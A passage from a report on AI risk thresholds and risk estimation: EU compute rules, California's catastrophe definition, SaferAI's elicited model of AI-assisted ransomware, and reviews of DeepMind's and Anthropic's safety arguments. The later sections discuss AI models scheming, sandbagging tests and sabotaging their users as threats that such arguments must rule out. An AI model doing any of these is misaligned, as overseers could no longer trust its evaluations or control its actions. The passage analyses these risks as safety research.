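| The same, but the generated data is public | None of the writing | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| The company adds reasoning training worth 25% of the initial run | The extra training | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
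| The company merges in a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ | Both models' training | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The model learns by imitating a much larger one | Not the larger model's own training | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |

In the second row, the total exceeds the threshold only because the discarded text counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 10 trillion tokens add 5 × 10²⁴. If only the trillion tokens that the company kept had counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Read literally, the rules would also let the company get back under the threshold by publishing the data, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other text on the internet, a practical reason that has little to do with risk.

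If an unrelated company did the reasoning training in the fourth row, that training would not count, since 25% is less than a third. Neither company would then normally have to notify the Commission of the model, even though it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

The guidelines also accept any estimate that a company believes is accurate to within 30%, so it could honestly report 9.0 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. Yet the guidelines call for totals in notifications to be given to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports.

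California's law also counts compute from later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the initial run, partly because later training used too little compute to matter. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but DeepSeek's 20% figure makes it harder to defend.

### Does a filter have to measure risk?

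Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can easily estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look. They would then base most of the safeguards on tests of the model itself.

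On this view, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations doesn't need the kind of derivation that Anthropic's biological uplift threshold for Claude Opus 4 needed, because crossing it mainly leads to more testing. The EU can also correct mistakes. A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold, but only if it notices the model.

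The best objection is that the link between compute and capability keeps changing, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount required fell by a factor of three every year, to use an illustrative figure, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, not far above the EU's line for a general-purpose model of any kind. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's rise had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

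Computation at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on hard problems when they use more computation to reason before answering, and none of that computation counts as training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Whether these trends justify raising or lowering the threshold depends partly on the regulator's aim. Erben and colleagues explain that a regulator who wants to cover every model with a given capability should lower it as algorithms improve, while one who wants to learn early about the most advanced models should raise it as training runs grow. Limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given capability are also reasons to raise it. The dispute over 10²⁵ is therefore partly about the law's purpose, which better measurements of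 compute won't settle.

They propose setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it twice a year. The "10 to 20" is also a judgment, but it is easier to discuss than 10²⁵ because a regulator knows roughly how many models its staff can examine. This threshold would still miss a model that was cheap to train but dangerous in one field. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 law article, makes a related criticism, accepting that companies need a clear line but arguing that legislators should choose the metric more carefully.

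### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident. Two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, even if one model helped with all of them.

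Summaries can make this threshold sound higher than it is. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it, but Brookings describes it as more than 50 deaths.

An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion in damage, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. By September 2025 the number of people had fallen to 50. Dividing the damage by the number of people gives $10 million per casualty in the earlier version, the same as the value per life in the safety-spending example above, and $20 million in the final version. The comparison is loose because injuries count as much as deaths, but the amount of damage equated with one casualty still doubled. The definition gives no calculation for either threshold.

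The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. A "material" risk could mean a one in ten chance of such harm or one in ten thousand, and each company has to decide which risks it will treat as material.

### Limits on risk itself

A limit on risk would need both a level of harm and a probability, like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates a better guide to danger than compute, but much harder to obtain. They would not use risk estimates as a first filter, because a regulator needs that filter before the model exists. A risk limit would fit better after developers have tested the model. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for risk modelling.

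Aviation regulators had records to start from. Their guidance explains that there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to failures of aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Even this admired standard therefore includes a number set by judgment, though most of its derivation uses counts of past accidents.

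An AI regulator who copied the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours would first have to decide which hours to count. Suppose a catastrophe means harm at California's level and the limit covers all causes together. If the regulator counts hours of use, and a billion people each use a chatbot for ten minutes a day, the limit permits 61 catastrophes a year. If the regulator instead treats each company as one aircraft in continuous flight, the limit permits eight companies together to cause one catastrophe in about 14,000 years. The first method permits nearly 900,000 times as many catastrophes as the second.

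The regulator would also have to choose between limiting the total risk and limiting the risk AI adds. Righetti estimates the risk of epidemics started by lone attackers or small groups at 0.15% a year even without further AI progress, which is about 21 times the stricter of those two limits. A cap on total risk set at that limit would forbid every new model because the existing risk already exceeds it. A cap on the added risk avoids this, but requires estimating what would have happened without the model.

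Another choice is whether to compare the limit with the mean or the median estimate, which differed greatly in the earthquake studies. If the limit applies to each company separately, the total can grow as more companies enter the market, unless the regulator divides a fixed allowance among them.

Companies already make many such choices when they decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that they don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but the taxonomy would make it easier to compare how much different companies have already decided to accept.

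## A model of AI-assisted cybercrime built from elicited numbers

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. The EU's Code of Practice calls for risk modelling and lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Murray and colleagues designed SaferAI's method for all four. In December 2025 the group published the method's first full application, which estimates the yearly cost of nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI.

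The model multiplies the same four factors as the toy model of annual harm: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. SaferAI published pages of reasons for its numbers, so outsiders can see where they would have chosen different ones.

### Nine scenarios and a baseline

SaferAI defines each attack scenario by its attacker, its target and the general type of attack. These three features gave 560 combinations, which the team cut to nine with advice from four cybersecurity experts. The nine scenarios range from an amateur defrauding small companies to a state agency stealing weapons designs. The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that late-2025 AI raises the risk in seven of the nine, but selecting scenarios this way made such a result likely.

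For each scenario, the team first estimated a baseline, the risk if criminals had no useful AI. It published one baseline in full, for ransomware groups of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Nobody has counted these groups, so the team worked down from a larger number:

| Step | Groups left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware services | 700 | Mostly assumed, from one service's known total |
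| About a third are ten-person groups | 200 | Assumed |
| 40% attack companies of this size | 80 | Judged from industry reports |
| 40% use both forms of extortion in the scenario | 32 | One industry report |
| 29% begin the attack in the way the scenario assumes | about 10 | Industry survey |

The team gave the final figure a range from 1 to 40. It chose 40% because that source had the most directly usable number. In other sources the team quotes, 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involve data theft, one of the two forms of extortion. Using 80% would double both the number of groups and the baseline harm. The team also estimated that about 80 ransomware services exist, but counted the affiliates of only eight.

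The team had three estimates of yearly attempts per group: 150 based on staff time, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the assumption that a group needs one ransom payment a month to stay motivated. It settled on 200. The two higher estimates use a 10% chance of success, but the finished model uses 6.4%, which would raise them to about 550 and 625, both above the team's upper limit of 500. If 200 attempts is right and 30% of victims pay, a 6.4% success rate would give each group about four payments a year, not the twelve assumed in the third estimate.

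The 6.4% is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps, all of which have to succeed. With damage of $815,000 per successful attack, mostly recovery costs, the baseline comes to about $100 million a year.

The team checked this against an outside figure. Scaled up to all ransomware affiliates, its model implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, and a firm that tracks cryptocurrency counted $813 million in 2024. This suggests that the model's factors multiply to roughly the right size, although the scaling relies on the same assumed 700 affiliates. The comparison can't show whether any one factor is right, because twice as many groups making half as many attempts would give the same total.

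### Placing an AI on the scale

To add AI to the model, SaferAI measured AI capability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. SaferAI ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked its tasks and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking.

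An expert then estimates a factor's value, assuming that a particular task is the hardest an AI can reliably do. The ransomware scenario has ten factors that need such estimates, and the team chose five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Comparing these estimates with the baseline gives the uplift.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team also needed a rule for placing them on this scale. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

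For Cybench, one of the team's methods counted the tasks solved, so it treated an AI that solved any 20 of the 42 tasks as able to do the first 20. The same method would have placed the BountyBench system at task 5 instead of 14. The team calls its procedure imperfect, and the data give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

The human experts' results for late-2025 AI also contain a discrepancy. They use a BountyBench task that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* ranks 13th in difficulty in its text but 16th in a table. If the table is right, the task is too hard for an AI placed at 14, and the experts' estimates may describe a more capable AI than the team meant, because the next easier task the experts considered ranks third.

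### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collected its experts' estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the material and answers alone. The organizers then show the group a summary of the answers and hold a discussion, concentrating on the largest disagreements. Afterwards each expert answers again in private and may keep the original estimate. The organizers combine the second set of answers. In this study, superforecasters led the discussion in an online workshop.

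Under the protocol, experts give four figures for every number: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. In an invented example, an expert says a group makes between 150 and 600 attempts a year, most likely 250, with 80% confidence in the range. Asking for the limits first is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Because experts state their own confidence, they don't have to work out a 5th or 95th percentile.

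A computer fits a distribution to each answer. In the example, the curve would peak at 250 and have 80% of its probability between 150 and 600. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which lowered the mean in Bates's first simulation. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so SaferAI, unlike Cooke, gives no extra weight to people who do well on test questions.

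### Nine experts, and a language model for the rest

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only the ransomware scenario, and this work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The team calls the nine experts a convenience sample. Experts willing to spend weeks on such a study may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, or more skeptical of it, and nothing published shows which.

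The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about the chances of success. Some thought AI would let less skilled groups enter the business, while others thought the main barrier was reputation and trust among criminals, which AI doesn't supply. AI could speed up most of the technical work, but a group might not want the police attention that more attacks would bring. A benchmark of hacking puzzles contains little evidence about whether more groups would form or whether each would attack more often.

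Some answers also looked careless. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

The team measured whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. A confident outlier may be right, so this measures deference more than accuracy.

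For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute. It gave the model descriptions of five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defense, and collected one set of estimates for each. It left out the discussion round because early tests showed that discussion didn't improve the estimates much.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for this approach in *Scalable Delphi*. Language models have read a lot of technical literature, they have given well-calibrated answers on some forecasting questions, and people can inspect and challenge their reasoning. If those abilities carry over to risk estimation, elicitation becomes cheap enough to use widely. Mario Fritz also worked on SaferAI's model, which provides a direct test of whether they carry over.

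The language model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Their figures for the increase in total risk differed more than tenfold in some results, with the human experts' figures always higher.

The difference in quantities is large enough to explain the difference in the total. If two of the multiplied quantities are each 70% lower, their product falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of its former value. The agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a step that already succeeds 80% of the time can only rise to 100%, so even people with opposite views of AI will give similar answers.

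This table shows how the harm builds up in the ransomware scenario by multiplying the language model's estimates of the most likely value of each factor. "Saturated" means an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group, per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
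| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual harm | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

Going from late-2025 AI to saturation multiplies the harm by 2.3. Using human experts instead of the language model can change the estimated increase by a factor of more than ten. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of uplift for comparison.

Multiplying the best guesses gives attackers a 6.4% chance of success without late-2025 AI and an 11% chance with it. SaferAI also published a table of simulation results, which gives 1.6% as the most common chance of success with late-2025 AI. That figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so comparing it with the 6.4% would wrongly suggest that AI lowers the attackers' chance of success.

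Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which group was more accurate, but it does reveal some of the language model's errors. The model sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although it had been told that an AI able to do the harder task could also do the easier one. Its ranges were also narrower than the human experts' ranges, which might mean that giving one model five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions.

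In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the language model's estimates implied that late-2025 AI *lowers* the risk. Part of the reduction came from the model's rationale that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, and the rest came from the shape of its ranges. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is (low + 4 × best + high) / 6. The baseline estimate for the number of ransomware groups has a low of 1, a best guess of 10 and a high of 40, which gives a mean of 13.5 if we treat the range as hard limits. If an estimator keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the expected number of groups falls to 10, a drop of about a quarter.

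The instructions to the language model also contain judgments. In their published prompts, Murray and colleagues tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past and that AI errors make an attacker more likely to fail. They describe one of the five imaginary experts as biased toward conservative estimates of what attackers can do. These instructions may have lowered the estimates, and another run with different wording would be enough to test this.

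SaferAI expected language models to become better estimators as their general abilities improved, and the models have become much better forecasters since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But forecasting contests use questions whose answers eventually become known, and we will probably never know how many criminal groups would exist if an AI could solve a particular puzzle.

### What the reviewer's test covered

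One cybersecurity expert checked all the language model's uplift estimates for implausible values, and an expert also reviewed each baseline. The evidence that such reviews work comes from the small experiment described earlier, in which a reviewer examined twelve probabilities and objected to all three that had been falsified.

The logs that Murray and colleagues published make the result look weaker. The reviewer knew in advance that the scenario might contain false values. Two of his three objections were mild. He called one set of estimates "probably a little high" and said the next felt a little high too. The logs also don't show how he responded to the nine genuine probabilities. If he called several of those a little high as well, his objections did not distinguish false values from genuine ones.

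| True value | False value | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | × 1.7 |
| 70% | 90% | × 1.3 |
| 90% | 25% | × 0.28 |

Together, the false values would have lowered the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 3.9%. A reviewer who saw only the final figure would have had little reason to object, because the errors partly cancel.

SaferAI also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. A reviewer who receives a finished estimate of 50% may accept it even if he would have estimated 30% on his own. Several experts could avoid this by building the baseline separately, but that would cost more.

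### Judgments outside the elicitation

The experts supplied values for factors that SaferAI had already chosen. Many other judgments went into the form of the model and the conditions it assumes, and no expert gave a range for them.

| Judgment | Likely effect on estimated harm |
|---|---|
| Which benchmark stands for which factor | Unknown |
| Ways to succeed that the model leaves out have zero probability | Too low |
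| A higher success rate doesn't attract more attackers | Too low |
| AI gives no uplift where the baseline is 85% or more | Too low, by a factor of 1.7 at most |
| Ranges cover doubt about averages, without separate estimates for rare disasters | Too low |
| Tests reveal everything the AI can do | Too low if they don't |
| Defenders don't respond to AI | Probably too high |
| Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI | Too high for a well-guarded model |

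The benchmark assignments are the hardest to assess. SaferAI linked five of the ten factors to BountyBench and five to Cybench. It used Cybench for the size of the ransom because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, and good encryption might strengthen an attacker's bargaining position. The team concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. An expert who has to give an estimate might overestimate the uplift by assuming that an AI good at puzzles is also a good negotiator, or underestimate it because they see no connection.

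The model also assigns zero probability to any route to success that it doesn't include. Reliability engineers often add a small "leak" probability for such routes, but Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity. Omitting it lowers the estimated harm both with and without AI. Whether it also lowers the estimated uplift depends on how much AI helps with the missing routes.

The missing link between success and the number of attackers resembles the correlated errors in the toy model. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and the number of groups is equally likely to be 10 or 30. If the two are independent, their product averages 2.0. If more groups join exactly when success is more likely, it averages 2.5, which is 25% higher. SaferAI's model captures some of this correlation, because experts estimate both factors for the same level of AI ability and each run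 uses a single expert's answers. But attackers in the model don't respond to how profitable their attacks turn out to be.

SaferAI skipped the steps covered by the 85% rule to save the experts' time, reasoning that a step that nearly always works has little room to improve. In the ransomware scenario, the four skipped steps have baselines of 85%, 90%, 90% and 85%, which multiply to 58.5%. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 1/0.585, or 1.7, so this is the largest error the rule could cause. If AI only halved their failure rates, the factor would be 1.3. The shortcut was reasonable, since the error is small compared with the disagreement between the human experts and the language model.

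More rows in the table are marked "too low" than "too high", but that doesn't show that the total is too low. Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them, and this could outweigh everything else. SaferAI assumed that defenses stay fixed because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a small company with no security staff, but it is less obvious for a large bank.

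### Which factors contribute most to the uncertainty

SaferAI measured each factor's contribution with Borgonovo's delta index. The index measures how far the whole distribution of results shifts, on average, once the value of one factor is known, whereas Sobol indices divide up the variance of the result. A factor that made no difference would score zero. By this measure, as noted earlier, all four factors contribute about equally, so learning the value of any one would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

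A rougher calculation from the language model's published ranges gives a less even picture for the ransomware scenario. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, the squared widths of their ranges on a logarithmic scale add up to the squared width of the total. We can therefore work out each factor's share:

| Factor | 90% range, late-2025 AI | Share of spread | Share at saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
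| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 45% | 33% |
| Groups | 4 to 58 | 27% | 31% |
| Attempts per group | 71 to 588 | 16% | 26% |
| Damage (recovery cost) | $0.3 million to $1.8 million | 13% | 10% |

These widths imply that the highest plausible total is about 200 times the lowest. SaferAI's simulation gives almost the same ratio, with a range from $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. Learning more about the chance of success would therefore be most useful in this scenario, and it is also the factor that laboratory trials could most easily measure.

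That advice depends on trusting the language model's ranges. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, so the same calculation with their answers would probably give more weight to the number of groups and attempts. Their distributions also became more lopsided as the assumed AI became more capable, with a growing chance of very large losses, which makes sense for abilities that nobody has yet observed. The language model's ranges did not change in this way.

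Neither calculation includes the judgments outside the elicitation, because they have no ranges.

### Does breaking up the question hide disagreement?

Experts could accept every factor in this model and still reject the total. They might think that a very profitable attack would attract imitators, that the easiest victims would run out, or that governments would step in if losses rose tenfold. The model includes none of these effects. If the organizers ask only about the separate factors, the experts may appear to agree when they actually disagree about how to combine the answers, which the organizers decided for them. On this view, it would be better to describe the AI in detail and ask experts directly how much damage it would cause.

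SaferAI defends breaking up the risk on the grounds that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research found that breaking up a question improves the answers. A broad question also leaves each expert to imagine a different attack, so widely varying totals might reflect different scenarios more than different beliefs about AI. Breaking up the risk also shows defenders which factor contributes most to it. The team concedes that it doesn't know whether multiplying the better answers to narrow questions together gives a better total. It would like to compare the two approaches, but says that limited time and the cost of experts have prevented it.

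The critics have the stronger case on accuracy. SaferAI chose the model's form, and we can't tell from factor-by-factor estimates alone how many of the nine experts would have endorsed it. Asking each expert for a total as well would have added one question to a list of 50. If the totals had differed much more than the products of their answers, that would have shown that the experts disagreed about the model's form. But a direct estimate alone would be hard to correct, because it wouldn't reveal errors like the inconsistent success rates behind SaferAI's 200 attempts.

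SaferAI presents its exact figures as a first attempt for others to criticize and doesn't recommend using them for decisions. It considers comparisons between factors or scenarios more useful than the dollar totals.

### What happens when AI saturates the benchmarks

SaferAI chose benchmarks that the best AI systems were still far from completing, but scores on Cybench rose quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% that autumn. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest models solved all or nearly all of the Cybench tasks it gave them. Scores on BountyBench are harder to follow. The best result SaferAI could use, 12.5%, came from an older OpenAI system, and the public leaderboard didn't yet include newer models.

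Saturating Cybench alone makes little difference. If we use the language model's estimates again, but set the five Cybench factors to their highest level and leave the five BountyBench factors at their late-2025 values, annual harm in the ransomware scenario rises from $258 million to $277 million, or 7%. Nearly all of the remaining rise to $590 million depends on BountyBench, so an up-to-date BountyBench score would help a user of this model much more than another Cybench result.

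A more basic problem is that the scale ends at the hardest task. Experts estimated the effects of an AI that could do that task but would usually fail at anything harder. Many current systems can do more, and the model gives them all the same values for any factor linked to a saturated benchmark. If greater ability leads to greater harm, the top estimates are now lower bounds. Extending the scale would require harder tests and another round of elicitation, which takes eight weeks per scenario, so the new tests might be out of date soon after the experts finished.

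Saturation also creates a chance to check the model. Murray and colleagues wrote that one of their ransomware models predicts that, once AI saturates BountyBench, attacks per group will rise enough for security firms to notice. With the language model's estimates, that rise is only 25% above the baseline, from 200 attempts a year to 250. A much larger rise would therefore support the human experts' higher estimates, if someone could separate the effect of AI from other year-to-year changes in cybercrime.

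## Two outside reviews of company safety arguments

SaferAI put a number on every factor in its cybercrime model, so readers who disagreed with one could change it and redo the calculation. AI companies mostly argue in words that their models are safe, which makes the judgments harder to find. In 2026, two outside groups looked for these judgments. One examined a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The other examined a report in which Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "low".

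### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

An AI *schemes* if it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is very hard to show that a model has no such goals. Google DeepMind therefore argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were.

DeepMind's first premise was that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to cause severe harm. Its second premise was that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. To support this premise, the company used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

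The second premise holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, so it could still be true if one set of tests were wrong. But a single cause could make both sets of tests misleading, for instance if the model deliberately did badly on them, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

The first premise has no such backup. If severe harm doesn't require both abilities, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

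### The Assurance 2.0 method

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, developed the method with the computer scientist John Rushby.

The method divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For a lift, the main claim might be that it can safely carry ten people, and the evidence might be a test in which it carried the weight of fifteen. The argument is the reason why passing that test supports the claim. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt any part of this. For example, the engineers may have tested the lift when it was new, and cables wear out. The developer must answer each defeater, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The goal is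 to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

Reviewers can also write *counter-cases*, full arguments that the safety case fails. People who build a system tend to look for evidence that it is safe, so Barrett and colleagues set out to show that it wasn't. Six of them worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the paper separately to avoid influencing one another.

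### How severe is "severe harm"?

DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, the company had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. For their review, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

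They then looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

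These are good examples because if an honest mistake can get past the checks, a saboteur may not need exceptional stealth. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by their standard. If severe harm means significantly harming humanity, probably neither was. Whether DeepMind's first premise has a known counterexample therefore depends on a threshold that DeepMind never stated.

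DeepMind also offered little support for that premise. It cited expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but the reviewers found that its sources showed only that this ability comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also claimed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI to employees.

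### From test results to real abilities

The threshold for stealth is stated in words, as "top human-level", so anyone applying it has to decide how many of the five tests a model with that ability would solve and how much a failure proves.

The answer depends partly on how much the tests overlap. Suppose a model with the ability solves each test 80% of the time and a model without it solves each 20% of the time. If the five tests are independent, the model without the ability is 16 times as likely to fail three or more. If all five measure the same thing, so that a model solves all or none, it is only four times as likely to fail. The reviewers thought the stealth tests were less independent than one might assume from their number.

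Barrett and colleagues rated how strongly the test results supported narrow and broad versions of DeepMind's claims:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| Lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| Doesn't reliably show the situational awareness that the tests measure | Moderate |
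| Lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

DeepMind's conclusion needs one of the broad claims, because the narrow ones only cover how the model behaved on particular tasks, and in real use it might have better tools or more background information. The reviewers added that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging.

Their ratings are judgments too. They considered using likelihood ratios, like the 16 and the 4 above, but gave none in their main text. They thought such numbers would be highly subjective, and their main doubt was whether the tests measured the right thing. Two reviewers who tried the weighing found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". Leaving out the numbers was reasonable, but without them a reader can't tell whether "weak" support means a ratio of 1.5 or 5.

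### A narrower claim

The reviewers also concluded that DeepMind's main claim, though worded very broadly, was meant to cover only harm from misalignment. It was unclear whether the claim included harm from a person misusing a scheming AI, or from plain mistakes. The paper applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory.

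The argument also holds only until the next regular tests. If a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes that any models it develops before then are below the danger level too. The company must also judge how much room to leave for progress between tests. The reviewers pointed out that some of the abilities being tested make AI products more useful, so developers are trying to increase them.

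They asked developers to disclose much more, and most of the items on their list would reveal a judgment:

| What developers should disclose | Judgment it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Which decision the safety case supports | How strong the evidence has to be |
| A definition of the harm, with reasons | How much harm counts |
| A description of the whole system, its users and their oversight | How closely the tests match real use |
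| How long the case is valid and what would end it | How much room to leave for progress |
| The analysis of hazards and their risks | Which routes to harm to include |
| Confidence in the main claim and the weakest parts of the case | How much weight each piece of evidence gets |

When evidence must stay confidential, they want developers to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

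Barrett and colleagues held the paper to the demanding standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose. If the paper was only a research exercise, the missing hazard analysis matters less. Also, probably no one can currently prove that a model isn't sandbagging. But the objections about the undefined harm and the unsupported first premise would apply even to a research paper. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field, and they praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize.

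### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic publishes broader reports on the catastrophic risks from all its models. It began with a trial run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model would act in a way that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of this phrase, which relies on two other vague phrases: the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a catastrophe.

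In February 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave four verdicts:

| Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automating research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

To reach its verdict on sabotage, Anthropic described the threat and then gave reasons to think its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not dangerous. Earlier models had behaved acceptably, tests had found no dangerous goals, and the model seemed unable to undermine those tests or to reliably carry out long, complex projects. Anthropic then considered its safeguards and eight specific ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. It made an overall judgment from this evidence without calculating a probability.

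Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, for example 50% or more, but it gave no starting probability. A 50% increase adds half a percentage point if the chance of catastrophe starts at 1%, and five points if it starts at 10%.

Anthropic then concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The missing probability matters most here, because the test requires comparing the size of the expected harm with the size of the benefit. A one in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people means 100,000 expected deaths, while a one in ten million chance means 100. Someone could describe either chance as very low but not negligible, yet a benefit large enough to justify the second might be far too small to justify the first.

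The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15, made a more formal argument. It separated known misalignment from two kinds that the company might have missed: one that affects nearly everything a model does, and one that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, Anthropic considered how likely it was, how much harm it could do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. This has the form of a multiplication, but the inputs are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

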